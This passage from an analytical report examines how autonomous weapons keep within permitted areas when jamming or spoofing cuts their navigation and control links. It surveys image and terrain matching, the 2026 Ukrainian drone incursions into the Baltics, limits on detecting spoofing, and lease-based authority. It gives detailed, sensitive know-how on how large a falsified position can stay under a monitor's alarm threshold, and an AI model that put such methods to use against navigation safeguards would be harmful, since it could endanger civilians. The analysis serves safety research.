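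On seven drone flights at about 100 metres, the method found the position every time with search radii of 6 and 9 kilometres, and five times out of seven with a radius of 12 kilometres. The final errors were between 4 and 41 metres. A weapon could therefore recover its position even if its inertial estimate was wrong by several kilometres, provided there are buildings below. But it would be hard to predict a failure from the number of buildings in view, because the method failed on flights where it had detected 87 and 121 buildings and succeeded on one where it had detected only 30.

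Ordinary cameras work poorly at night, so Allen and Greeff (2026), in *Lights Out*, used a thermal camera. Their software labels areas of each image as classes such as buildings, roads, trees and water, and aligns the edges between these areas with a three-dimensional map. Over 6.5 kilometres of night flight, the root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, was 2.18 metres after correction for bias. About 6 per cent of images gave errors above 5 metres.

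Most of the large errors came from a few places. On one route, 25 of the 27 worst images were from three small areas, where a large building filled the view or the software got the shoreline wrong. At a fourth site, which is not included in the average, the drone flew at only 50 metres, and most images showed a single kind of surface, with too few edges to align.

Two features of the test would be hard to reproduce in war. The researchers built their map from daytime flights over the same sites, and an armed force may be unable to make such flights behind enemy lines. The software also searched only 30 metres in each direction from a position it already had. With an accelerometer bias of 0.001 g and a gyroscope drift of 10 degrees an hour, the inertial error passes 30 metres in just under a minute. A weapon that went longer without a fix might search in the wrong place.

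Satellite images are easier to get than purpose-made maps but work less well. *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization under Low-altitude Multi-view Observation* (2025) reports that its system placed the drone within 20 metres of its true position in 94.2 per cent of cases using maps made from aerial photography. It was significantly less accurate with satellite maps, partly because they were coarser and partly because the images dated from a different time. The time difference probably matters more at a front line, where shelling and fires can change the ground within days.

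Some ground has few features to match to a map, even a new one. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) found larger errors over forests and open fields, and linked larger heading errors to a river. Snow can also make visual odometry less accurate. In this method, software estimates movement by comparing successive pictures. Many systems depend on it between position fixes, although it only slows the growth of the error. *One year in a forest* (2026) tested three visual odometry programs on a ground vehicle and identified flat, featureless snow as the main source of drift. On winter images alone, the error exceeded 7 per cent for one program and 30 per cent for another.

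Image matching can also give a wrong position that looks right. *SCC-Loc* (2026) calls lookalike places "visual decoys" and warns that they can give consistent matches with a low measured error. In one example in *Towards Lifelong Aerial Autonomy* (2026), one method placed an aerial image about 34.5 kilometres from its true location, while another was 51 metres off. An inertial estimate would expose a 34.5-kilometre mistake early in a flight, because the weapon could not have travelled that far. But once the inertial estimate's own error had reached 500 metres, it would not expose a false match to a lookalike street 300 metres away.

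A protection level has to allow for such mistakes, so calculating one requires knowing how often they happen. Bruvik and colleagues point out that there are historical records of faults in satellite navigation, but nothing comparable for neural networks that pick out landmarks. They therefore assumed a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per landmark and calculated the protection level for a simulated camera 1 kilometre from a runway. Along the direction of approach, it was over 400 metres when the camera used only the four corners of the runway, and about 32 metres when it used 20 landmarks.

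These figures depend on the assumed rate, and the flight tests are too small to measure the actual rate. Allen and Greeff's 1,373 images are too few to show whether a serious error occurs once in 10,000 images or once in 100,000. Image matching can give a weapon a position that is usually accurate to within tens of metres, but nobody can yet calculate a well-founded protection level for it.

### Terrain heights and other signals

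Terrain matching compares heights instead of pictures. An altimeter measures the height of the ground beneath the weapon, and software looks for the same pattern in a stored elevation map. According to the Belfer Center's paper, the first system was fielded in 1983, and the method works through cloud but performs poorly over flat or featureless regions. Open water is an extreme case because its surface has no fixed relief to match.

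*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern version that won a German competition for autonomous flight. Drones had to stay below 25 metres and follow waypoints without satellite navigation. The winning drone used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to build a height map of its surroundings up to 60 metres across. Its software detected height differences of more than 5 metres, such as the edges of buildings and trees, and compared them with a public height map. It kept many candidate positions, updated them using odometry, and gave more weight to those that fitted the public map.

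In the competition flights, the corrected position had a root-mean-square error of about 11 metres or less, while the error from odometry with a compass reached 53 metres. On two of the six flights, the corrected position was 1 or 2 metres worse than odometry alone, but the team had to reconstruct the true path by hand, so differences that small mean little. The drone relied mostly on odometry over open fields. Its compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees in some areas, so the magnetometers that helped in Woodman's example are not a dependable remedy either.

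The competition also suggests how hard the task is outside a laboratory, since only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously. Some teams tried matching camera pictures to satellite images, but this proved highly unreliable so close to the ground. The winning method has a weakness for military use because it depends on trees and buildings, which heavy fighting destroys.

A receiver can also work out its position from the signals of mobile phone masts, television transmitters or communications satellites whose locations are known. According to the Belfer Center's paper, these signals are useful in cities but vulnerable to jamming and to the destruction of the transmitters. Companies are also planning navigation satellites in low orbits, but these would be vulnerable to anti-satellite weapons, as GPS is. Magnetic navigation needs no transmitter because it matches local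 variations in the Earth's magnetic field to a map, but no public high-resolution map of those variations covers the whole globe.

Because each method fails in different conditions, the paper recommends a cascade that switches from one to the next. Its demonstration, loc8, simulated a 25-kilometre flight across Pratas Atoll in the South China Sea under full cloud. Of the 44 checkpoints, terrain matching gave fixes at 31, magnetic matching at 10 and image matching at none. The remaining three relied on inertial navigation. The paper presents loc8 as an illustration of the architecture, not a flight test. The terrain result is weak evidence of real performance because the atoll is mostly water and low reef, where a real terrain-matching system would have very little to match.

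### Two position sources and an alarm

A weapon with several position sources needs a way to tell which are reliable. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT* (positioning, navigation and timing), by Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, describes software built for this purpose in VAIPOSA, a project funded by the European Space Agency. The system has a satellite receiver and a pair of cameras that estimate movement with the help of neural networks. A runtime monitor, the "safety cage", checks both sources before another component combines them.

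The cage first applies hard cut-offs. It blocks the satellite position if the protection level, an error bound with a 2-in-a-billion risk of being exceeded, is larger than a limit based on the width of the road. It blocks the camera source if an image stays frozen for 2 seconds or a camera stops responding for 10. If both sources fail their checks, no trustworthy position source remains, and the cage sends a critical alarm to the vehicle's controller.

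A source that passes the cut-offs receives a weight between 0 and 1. The satellite weight falls to one half when the protection level reaches 1.5 times its recent average. The camera weight falls to one half when the number of recognisable points in the image drops to half its recent average, as might happen in fog, smoke or a dark tunnel. Two other checks can lower the camera weight further. Comparing each value with its recent average makes the cage sensitive to sudden changes, but a slow deterioration also shifts the average, so it may have little effect on the weight.

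The team tested the system in 360 simulated drives, each with one fault. The table summarises the root-mean-square position errors calculated for each drive.

| System | Mean | Median | Worst drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cage | 8.5 m | 4.9 m | 84 m |
| Fixed weights | 23.4 m | 6.1 m | 660 m |
| Satellite only | 62.7 m | 20.1 m | 3,140 m |
| Cameras only | 68.3 m | 16.2 m | 1,094 m |

In a typical drive, the cage reduced position error by only about a metre compared with fixed weights. Most of its advantage came from preventing very large errors, which matters most for a containment test.

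The conditions in this test differed greatly from those a jammed weapon would face. Gomez and colleagues designed the system for road vehicles and tested it only in simulation. They simplified the faults to missing satellites and black or frozen camera images. The faults never disabled satellite navigation and the camera at the same time, though a weapon might well meet jamming and smoke together. The system also had no inertial sensors.

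The cameras measure only movement, so the position error grows for as long as the satellite source is blocked. The camera source can still pass every check during this time, in which case no alarm sounds. The team has not yet developed a protection level for the combined position, and a weapon using this design could not run the containment test without one.

### What a clock still establishes

If every position source fails, the weapon can still use its onboard clock and known top speed to limit where it could be. Speed multiplied by the time since the last trusted fix gives the greatest distance it can have travelled in still air, and even a cheap clock gains or loses far less than a second in ten minutes. At 150 kilometres per hour, the weapon can travel 25 kilometres in that time. A steady tailwind of 40 kilometres per hour adds almost 7 kilometres, and planners must also add the protection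 level of the last fix.

The resulting area is large, since a circle with a radius of 25 kilometres covers nearly 2,000 square kilometres. But the bound doesn't depend on light, terrain or the quality of any sensor, and it grows only in proportion to time. With a bias of 0.001 g and a drift of 10 degrees an hour, the inertial error exceeds the distance flown after about 12 minutes. After that, elapsed time and top speed give a tighter bound on the weapon's position than its inertial system does.

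Civil aviation uses a similar calculation for drones that fly out of control. Under *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), operators must consider the ground that a drone could reach in 3 minutes at maximum speed, using a distance of at least 5 kilometres and at most 35. The guidance assumes that the drone flies off in a random direction for a random time, so operators may use the average population density of the area. These assumptions don't suit a weapon that is still flying toward a target, because its direction is not random and it could keep going for much longer than 3 minutes.

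Planners can also use the calculation in reverse to set a time limit. If the last trusted fix is 5 kilometres inside the nearest boundary, a weapon with a top speed of 150 kilometres per hour needs at least 2 minutes to leave the area in still air, or about 95 seconds with a 40-kilometre-per-hour tailwind. If the time limit is shorter than this, the weapon stays inside even if it receives no further information about its position.

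Jamming may begin immediately after launch, so a cautious planner would treat the launch point as the last trusted fix. A weapon allowed to fly for 10 minutes would then need a launch point at least 25 kilometres from every boundary, in an area more than 50 kilometres across. A commander probably could not judge the risk to civilians across an area that large. Cutting the time limit to 2 minutes reduces the required distance from each boundary to 5 kilometres.

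This works only if the weapon starts inside the permitted area, but many weapons take off from their own side's territory and have to fly there first. Elapsed time can rule out places too far away to reach, but it can't confirm that a weapon has arrived anywhere. A weapon that loses its position on the way therefore needs a new trusted fix after it crosses the boundary. The time limit would then run from that fix and depend on how far inside the boundary the weapon was then.

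## Can a weapon tell that its position is being falsified?

A time limit that starts at a trusted position fix keeps a weapon inside its area only if that fix was accurate. In 2026, Ukrainian long-range drones repeatedly strayed into countries Ukraine was not attacking, and officials blamed Russian jamming and spoofing. The drones were flying to oil ports and refineries in north-west Russia, on routes close to Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Finland.

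On 23 March one of them crashed near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania. Lithuanian radar had not detected it, according to Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026) in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*. Two days later a drone crashed in Latvia's Krāslava district and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, without disrupting the electricity supply. On 29 March two more crashed near Kouvola in Finland, according to Hubenko (2026) in *Finland reports drone crashes, alleges territorial violation*.

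The incident with the largest political effect came on 7 May. Two drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one struck an empty oil storage tank in Rēzekne, nearly 50 kilometres from the border, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Prime Minister Evika Siliņa fired her defence minister, blaming him for the lack of air defences. She then lost a coalition partner and her majority, and resigned within days.

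On 19 May a drone crossed from Russia into south-eastern Estonia at about noon, and a Romanian fighter on a NATO mission shot it down with a single missile at 12:14 (Hallam, *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*, 2026). NATO told Reuters that its Baltic air mission had never before fired a missile in the alliance's defence (*Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026).

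Latvia blamed Russian electronic warfare for another drone shot down over its territory that summer, according to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*. On 1 September one drone entered Estonia and another turned back just before the border city of Narva, according to *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026). On the night before 11 November at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace. One of the warnings covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). There were no reports of injuries.

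### What is known about the cause

In most cases Ukraine and the Baltic states have confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian. The Estonian military reported heavy Russian GPS jamming and spoofing at the time of the 19 May incident. How the interference affected any particular drone is less certain. Hyndle-Hussein and colleagues called electronic warfare the likely cause of the March crashes, and Finland's prime minister only suggested that jamming might explain the two near Kouvola. In late May a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that Ukraine was still investigating how Russia made the drones veer off course.

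Sources disagree on whether Russia sent the drones there on purpose. Ukraine's foreign ministry says it did, and says Ukraine has intelligence to support this. A Ukrainian official quoted in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) said Russia was using spoofing to divert drones into the Baltic states. An adviser to Lithuania's president thought deliberate redirection was possible. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calls claims of systematic redirection "likely exaggerated" in *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives* and thinks disrupted navigation explains most cases better.

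The crash sites alone can't show whether a drone was jammed or spoofed. A jammed drone drifts as its inertial errors grow, while a spoofed one can be led to a chosen place, but either can end up in the same place in Latvia. The planned route also matters. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew its drones close to the Baltic border to deter Russia from firing at them. Ukraine denies this, but if it is true, a fairly small navigation error would have been enough to carry a drone across the border.

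No public evidence shows that these drones chose their own targets. Ukraine was attacking oil tanks in Russia, so a camera might have picked out the one in Rēzekne, but the drone could also have hit it by chance. The incidents are better evidence of how far a weapon can stray from its intended area than of how it selects targets.

Most of the known countermeasures are meant to find and stop stray drones. Lithuania allocated €500 million in 2025 to improve detection, especially at low altitudes, and Latvia and Estonia each expected three new air-defence batteries in 2026. By June the Baltic states were also seeking help from Ukrainian drone veterans (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Ukrainian Drone Veterans Head to Baltics*). Estonian officials told Kyiv they expected it to control its drones better, and the Baltic states were discussing technical and operational changes with Ukraine. If Ukraine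 has changed how the drones navigate, this had not ended the incursions by November.

### A false report of "inside"

Suppose a weapon has flown 1 kilometre outside its permitted area, while false signals place it 2 kilometres inside. Its receiver gives a protection level of 20 metres, so the weapon passes the containment test and the monitor reports "inside". Jamming would eventually change the result to "unable to tell" and start whatever response the designers had planned for that case. Under spoofing, that response does not start because the monitor still reports "inside".

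The protection level does not guard against a falsified position. The small stated probability that the position error will exceed it is based on experience of ordinary faults, such as a failing satellite, and there is no comparable failure rate for an opponent who chooses the error. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on smartphones, lists the defeat of geofences among the consequences of spoofing.

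Spoofing can also push a weapon off course while hiding the error. A weapon following a planned path steers to keep its reported position on that path. If the reported position drifts slowly east, the weapon steers west and appears to stay on course. In a simulation in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026), a drone moved up to 5.6 metres off course while its satellite position showed no displacement, and none of the autopilot's built-in alarms went off.

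Time limits are vulnerable in the same way if the weapon sets its clock by satellite. Argo and colleagues describe an accident at a navigation conference in 2017, when someone failed to shut down a signal simulator properly. Many phones within about 10 metres locked onto it and showed the wrong date or time.

### Checks on the signal

One defence is to measure the power of the incoming signal. Genuine satellite signals are normally weaker than the background noise in the receiver. A circuit called automatic gain control adjusts the amplification to suit the total power, so a sudden fall in gain suggests that someone nearby is transmitting. This check works only if the false signals add noticeable power and nothing else does. Near a front line, jamming also lowers the gain, so the weapon may detect only that there is some kind of interference.

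The direction of the signals is more informative. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, whereas those from a single spoofer all come from one place. To measure direction, a receiver usually needs several antennas, which add cost and weight. The check can also fail if reflections from buildings distort the measurement or if the attacker imitates the expected directions, which sophisticated attackers can do, according to Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*.

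Authentication uses cryptography to show that a signal originated with a real satellite. Both the satellites and the receiver must support it, which Liu and Papadimitratos describe as costly to arrange on a large scale. Authentication also doesn't show that the signal came directly from the satellite, because an attacker can record or relay a genuine signal from elsewhere and its cryptographic mark will still be valid.

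A relayed signal arrives late, so an accurate clock could expose it. But radio waves travel a kilometre in about 3 microseconds, and an ordinary quartz clock can drift by much more than that during ten minutes of jamming. After a long interruption, the weapon may be unable to distinguish a short delay from its own clock error. Authentication rules out invented signals, but an authentic signal that has been relayed can still give a false position.

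### Comparison with other sources

The monitor can check whether the resulting position makes sense, without examining the signal. The most widely available comparison is with inertial sensors, which radio signals do not affect. If the satellite position jumps 2 kilometres in a second and the accelerometers measure nothing unusual, the position is false. This comparison works only if the inertial estimate started from a true position and its errors have stayed small since.

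A receiver can also compare its satellite position with positions derived from mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi transmitters. Liu and Papadimitratos developed a method for phones that combines these positions with motion measurements. It fits a smooth path through the recent positions, subject to the measured speed and acceleration, and estimates how uncertain each source is. It then checks whether the satellite position is an outlier. The researchers tested it in simulated driving and on Android phones under real attacks at the Jammertest 2024 trials. At a low rate of false alarms, it detected up to three times as many attacks as the methods they compared it with.

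That result depends on the attacker falsifying only the satellite signals. The researchers allowed for interference that makes the networks unavailable, but not for fake phone masts, and a military opponent could attempt both.

Matching camera images or terrain heights to a map uses no radio, so an opponent would have to alter the ground or interfere with the sensor to falsify the result. The check assumes a recent map, recognisable ground and a search that does not start from the false position. If a spoofed receiver supplied a starting position 5 kilometres off, a 30-metre search like Allen and Greeff's would exclude the weapon's true location. The software would probably find no match, which could look like an ordinary failure over difficult ground, or it might accept a similar-looking place. A search over several kilometres, such as the one Terlizzi and Fathian tested, could find a position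 that conflicts with the receiver's.

### How large an error can go unnoticed

All of these comparisons need a tolerance, because two honest sources never agree exactly. Suppose the satellite position is wrong by *b*, and an independent reference, such as an inertial estimate, is wrong by *d*. The monitor can't observe either error. It can measure only the difference between the two positions, *b* − *d*, and it raises an alarm when the size of that difference exceeds a tolerance τ. If the reference can have drifted by at most *D*(*t*) in the *t* seconds since the last trusted fix, the largest error that can pass without an alarm is

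*b*max = τ + *D*(*t*).

The inertial system from the earlier example, with a bias of 0.001 g and a drift of 10 degrees an hour, may be wrong by 35 metres after 60 seconds. With a tolerance of 50 metres, a false position could then be off by 85 metres without setting off an alarm. After 5 minutes, it could be off by about 2.65 kilometres. A large jump soon after the last trusted fix would set off the alarm, but a false position that moves away from the true one slowly enough would stay within the growing limit.

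A smaller tolerance τ helps only until it falls below the drift the reference might have in normal operation. Below that, the monitor will raise false alarms. To avoid this, designers may set τ equal to the expected drift, and the largest undetected error is then twice that drift.

Park and Yoo derived the same factor of two for a false position that moves at a steady speed. Their monitor detects the attack only if the false position moves faster than 2γ/(1 − *t*s/*T*), where γ is the reference's drift rate, *t*s is the time the attack starts and *T* is the time the run ends. In their standard 80-second run, with the attack starting after 20 seconds, this threshold is 2.67γ. Their simulations gave 2.66γ plus 1.3 centimetres per second, which they attribute to measurement noise. If the reference drifts at 3 centimetres per second, an attack could therefore move the position by about 5.6 metres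 in the remaining minute without being detected.

The inertial estimate alone places the weapon within *D*(*t*) of a known point. A satellite position that has passed the comparison is guaranteed only to within τ + *D*(*t*), which is larger. A genuine satellite signal makes the position much more accurate, but when an opponent might be spoofing the signal, passing the comparison does not extend the time for which the containment test can prove that the weapon is inside.

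The guarantee also disappears if the reference isn't independent. Navigation software normally uses the satellite position to correct the inertial estimate, so a false position gradually shifts the reference too. In a simple case, the software resets the inertial estimate to the satellite position every second and accepts any difference of up to 2 metres. The false position could then move 1.2 kilometres in ten minutes without failing a comparison. Real systems blend the two sources, which changes how fast this can happen but doesn't remove the weakness. One remedy is to keep a second inertial estimate that takes no satellite corrections after the last trusted fix, although its error then keeps growing.

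A monitor can improve on a fixed tolerance by looking for a pattern in many small disagreements. Park and Yoo analysed the sequence of corrections inside a simulated autopilot and detected all 20 attacks at each speed they tried between 2 and 20 centimetres per second. In a separate set of slower attacks, they detected 10 out of 10 at 1 centimetre per second but only 1 out of 10 at 0.5 centimetres per second. The latter result is no better than chance, because the monitor also raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 normal runs.

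### How many honest sources are enough

An alarm shows that two sources disagree, but not which is false. Control theorists study when a system can recover its true state, such as its position and velocity, even when an attacker has falsified some of its sensors. In a widely used result, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi showed that this is possible only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors (*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, 2012).

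To recover the true state, it is necessary but not always sufficient that fewer than half the sensors are falsified. The remaining sensors must also be able to determine the state from their readings over time, a property called observability. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation*, explain the condition by analogy with the codes that correct errors in digital messages. Suppose there are *p* sensors, and θ is the smallest number such that any θ of them can determine the state. The system can then recover the true state despite as many as *k* falsified sensors if 2*k* is no greater than *p* − θ. It can detect that falsification has occurred when as many as *p* − θ sensors are falsified, which is twice the limit for recovery when *p* − θ is even.

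Detecting falsified readings is easier than working out the true state, because an attacker must change more readings to avoid detection. Two different states can produce the same readings on at most θ − 1 sensors, so their readings differ on at least *p* − θ + 1. To make one state look like the other, the attacker must change all the readings that differ. If the attacker changes fewer, the readings contradict each other and the system can raise an alarm. But changing only half of them can make the readings fit both states equally well, so the system can't tell which state is the true one.

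Mishra and colleagues give an example with five sensors, any two of which would normally be enough to determine the system's state. Two possible states would produce the same reading on sensor 1 and different readings on the other four. If an attacker falsifies two of those four, the readings could mean that the system is in the first state and sensors 4 and 5 are false, or that it is in the second state and sensors 2 and 3 are false.

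In the simplest case, each of a weapon's sources gives a complete position. With two sources, a satellite receiver and an image matcher, the weapon can detect that one is false but can't tell which. Adding a terrain matcher lets two correct sources outvote a false one. If two of the three are false and agree with each other, the weapon can still detect a disagreement, but the vote will favour the wrong position. Only working sources count, so if snow stops the image matcher, the weapon is back to two.

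Sensors that measure only movement are less useful for detecting a false position than the same number of sensors that measure position. A weapon might have a satellite receiver, an inertial system and a camera that estimates motion from successive pictures. Without a known starting point, the inertial system and camera can't determine a position, even together. All three sensors are therefore necessary, θ equals *p*, and the theory can't guarantee that the weapon will detect even one falsified sensor. If the satellite position was wrong by 3 kilometres from the start, every movement the other two sensors measured would still be consistent with it. A surveyed launch point would expose this error, which is one reason the last trusted fix matters so much.

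The original result assumes linear equations of motion, sensors without noise and an attacker who always controls the same sensors. Mishra and colleagues extended it to random noise. Their method runs a separate estimator for every group of *p* − *k* sensors and checks whether each group's readings fit its estimate about as well as normal noise would allow. It may accept a group that includes a falsified sensor, but only if the average error stays within the bound the noise allows. The proof requires averaging over a long enough period, which a weapon in the last minute of an attack may not have.

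The other assumptions have been hard to drop. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still assumes a fixed set of attacked sensors and a known maximum number of them. A weapon's designers can choose how many false sources it should tolerate, but an opponent may falsify more than that.

### Drones that share the same error

Drones that fly together can check one another's positions. Each measures its distance to the others by radio and compares it with the distance implied by their satellite positions. If one drone's position is false, the distances no longer match. The check fails when the same false shift affects every drone. Park and Yoo examine this case in their August 2026 study. If all the reported positions move east by 10 metres, or even 50 kilometres, the distances between them do not change, so no check based only on relative positions can reveal the error.

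The remedy is an anchor, a position source that doesn't rely on satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known places. In the main simulations, eight drones flew 5 metres apart and half of them had an anchor. The table shows how well each method separated attacks from normal flights over 200 runs at each speed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | False shift of 2 cm/s | 5 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
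|---|---|---|---|
| Compare distances between drones | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Test whether all positions and distances can fit together | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Compare with anchors | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compare with anchors and distances combined | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A more exact version of the second method flagged only 1 of 60 attacks, or 1.7 per cent, below the 5 per cent false-alarm rate it was set to allow. An attacker would find it hard to shift every drone in a large group by exactly the same amount, so Park and Yoo also simulated small differences between the drones, based on measurements from real spoofing equipment. The distance check still flagged attacks no more often than its false-alarm rate.

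Anchors also let the group recover its true positions. The software works out the shape of the formation from the measured distances, then fits that shape to the anchored positions to locate every drone, discarding any anchor that is inconsistent with the majority. This requires at least three accurate anchors that are not in a straight line, though one is enough to detect a shared shift. In 20 runs with eight simulated autopilots, spoofing moved the drones about 10.1 metres. The software located the four drones that had no anchors with a median error of 0.39 metres.

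Here too, accurate recovery requires more than half of the anchors to be unfalsified. The recovery error was 0.31 metres with a quarter of the anchors falsified and 2.27 metres with half falsified. Faults that anchors share are also dangerous. When 10 per cent of the anchors failed together, the detection rate fell from 100 to 17 per cent.

These results all come from simulations, without radio equipment or real aircraft, and the anchors worked under favourable conditions. The simulated camera tracked its position to about 6 centimetres while the landmarks were in view, but its error rose sharply once the drone had drifted more than about 4 metres and the landmarks began to leave the picture. A weapon over unfamiliar ground would need an anchor that works across a much larger area, such as the wide map searches described earlier. A weapon flying alone can use its anchor to detect a false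 position, but it has no other drones to compare against if the anchor is wrong.

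## What can a weapon no longer check once its control link is cut?

A commander's decision to call off an attack can reach a weapon only as a message, which jamming can block. By contrast, a weapon that has lost its position can recover it without outside help by using a camera that recognises landmarks.

### What the weapon can check alone

Without a link, a weapon can still measure elapsed time, detect many of its own faults, estimate its position for a while and judge whether its camera image is bright enough to use. Other conditions depend partly or wholly on information from elsewhere.

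| Condition | What the weapon can observe | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has cancelled the attack | Nothing | A message from the commander or operator |
| No ceasefire has begun | Nothing, unless planners loaded a start time before launch | News of a ceasefire agreed after launch |
| Friendly forces have not moved in | Vehicles and people in view, which may look like the enemy's | The units' own position reports |
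| No civilians have arrived | People in view | Reports of people indoors or out of view |
| The operator still judges the target valid | Whether the tracked object looks the same | The operator's decision, which may rest on new intelligence |

Software could help most by detecting people who have newly arrived near a target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by the American research organisation CNA, suggests using image recognition to spot them and alert the forces involved, who may be too focused on the target to notice. If the control link fails, the alert won't reach those forces, and the weapon's own software would have to decide whether to stop.

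The operator also loses information. Without video from the weapon, the operator can't see whether the target has changed, and may send poorly informed commands if the link still carries them.

### What silence establishes

In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) worked out what one computer can infer when it hears nothing from another. Suppose an operator always sends a message when cancelling an attack, and the link always delivers it within one second. If no message arrives, the weapon can infer that the operator had not cancelled the attack as of one second ago. If the sender or the link can fail, silence shows only that either the operator had not cancelled or something failed. A weapon that detects jamming already has evidence of a failure, so silence gives it no information about whether the attack was cancelled.

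Goren and Moses also use the principle, from earlier work, that if a fact must be true whenever a computer takes an action, the computer must know that fact when it acts. A jammed weapon can't know whether someone has cancelled the attack, so it can't guarantee that it will attack only if nobody has. It could follow a weaker rule, such as attacking only if the operator still approved 30 seconds ago.

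More observers would help only if some of their messages could get through. Goren and Moses show that if at most two senders can fail, and three would each report a problem, silence from all three proves there is no problem. But this rule depends on working links. One jammer near the weapon could block all three messages, so the observers would need channels that jammer can't block.

### Authority until revoked, or until it expires

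If a weapon is designed to keep its authority until it receives a revocation, jamming preserves that authority by blocking the revocation. The VGI-9 drones described earlier work this way in practice, since once locked on, they continue to the target if the link fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) calls this kind of autonomy a "fail-safe" that allows a mission to succeed despite electronic warfare. In safety engineering, the term usually means instead that a failure leaves the system in a safe state.

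Alternatively, authority can expire unless the operator renews it. Computer scientists call this a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. The paper uses leases to manage copies of files. While a workstation holds a lease on a file, the server must get the workstation's approval before changing it. If the server can't reach the workstation, it waits until the lease expires, which requires no message between them, and then makes the change.

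The same arrangement would help a commander who has lost contact with a weapon. Once the lease expires, the commander can move troops into the area without fear that the weapon will attack them, provided it reliably stops when its authority ends. Authority that lasts until revoked is in effect a lease that never expires, so the commander might have to wait until the weapon ran out of fuel.

Engineers have recently applied leases to physical machines. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026), an excavator may start a movement only under a lease with an expiry time. A monitor then checks at fixed intervals whether the authority still holds. A withdrawal may therefore go undetected for up to one interval, and the machine needs more time to respond after that.

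*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), a paper on AI agents, adds the rule that a single lease must cover every part of a protected action. Suppose a weapon has one lease to attack tanks across a wide area and another to attack any vehicle in a small area. Without this rule, its software might combine the two and attack any vehicle in the wide area.

If a ground station renews the lease automatically, the renewals show only that the station and the link are working. To show that the operator still judges the target valid, each renewal has to depend on a decision by the operator.

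### One cancelled attack under both designs

Suppose each renewal gives a weapon 30 seconds of authority. The link fails 90 seconds before impact, and the operator sends a cancellation 60 seconds before impact.

If authority lasts until revoked, the weapon never receives the cancellation and strikes a minute after the operator called off the attack. With a lease, the last renewal must have arrived by the time the link failed, so the weapon's authority ends at least a minute before impact, which gives it time to break off. If the last renewal came 20 seconds before the link failed, the authority ends 80 seconds before impact.

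The lease stops the attack because the link failed, and it would do the same if the operator had not cancelled.

| Design | The operator cancels | The operator does not cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Authority until revoked | Strikes against the operator's decision | Strikes as the operator intended |
| 30-second lease | Stops as the operator intended | Stops against the operator's wishes |

Each design produces the same action in both columns because the weapon receives the same data in both. Changing the lease length does not solve this problem. If a two-minute lease were renewed just as the link failed, the authority would outlast the attack, and the weapon would complete the attack whether the operator still wanted it or had cancelled it. The lease length sets both the longest gap in contact that an attack can survive and the longest time a weapon can act on outdated authority.

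Gray and Cheriton subtract the time a message takes to arrive, and an allowance for clock error, from the holder's lease. With one second for delivery and half a second for clock error, a 30-second lease leaves the weapon 28.5 seconds. The weapon also needs a countdown timer that spoofed satellite signals can't reset.

Leases give an opponent another reason to jam. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "authority-denial attack", in which an adversary triggers a safety rule to stop a system from acting. The target's protection depends on the jammer's range. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour crosses the 200 to 300 metres covered by a portable jammer in about 7 to 11 seconds. If renewals arrive every 10 seconds until the drone comes within range, a 30-second lease will last until impact. If a large installation jams several kilometres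 of the approach, the lease will expire before the drone reaches the target.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, answers this objection in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He says that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged does not defeat jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". In his proposal, the weapon loses only the permissions that depend on the missing evidence, so it might still navigate and observe after losing permission to attack. The weapon remains useful, but it still could not attack a target covered by a large jammer.

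Oktenli is more concerned about what happens when the signal returns. If one clean signal restores full permission, an opponent who switches a jammer on and off can influence when the weapon may attack. He therefore wants permissions to end immediately but return only after sustained evidence, independent confirmation or new input from the operator.

### A few seconds or several hours

The blind interval is the time between the last information a weapon receives from outside and its impact. If it is short enough, even a working link may make no difference. In April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia, and a passenger train came into view while the bomb was in flight. NATO said the person guiding the bomb saw movement with less than a second left and could not divert it. A critic's technical report argued there was more time, but a committee at the International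 Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the case and concluded that it was still probably less than 7 or 8 seconds. This strike and a second one on the same bridge killed at least ten people.

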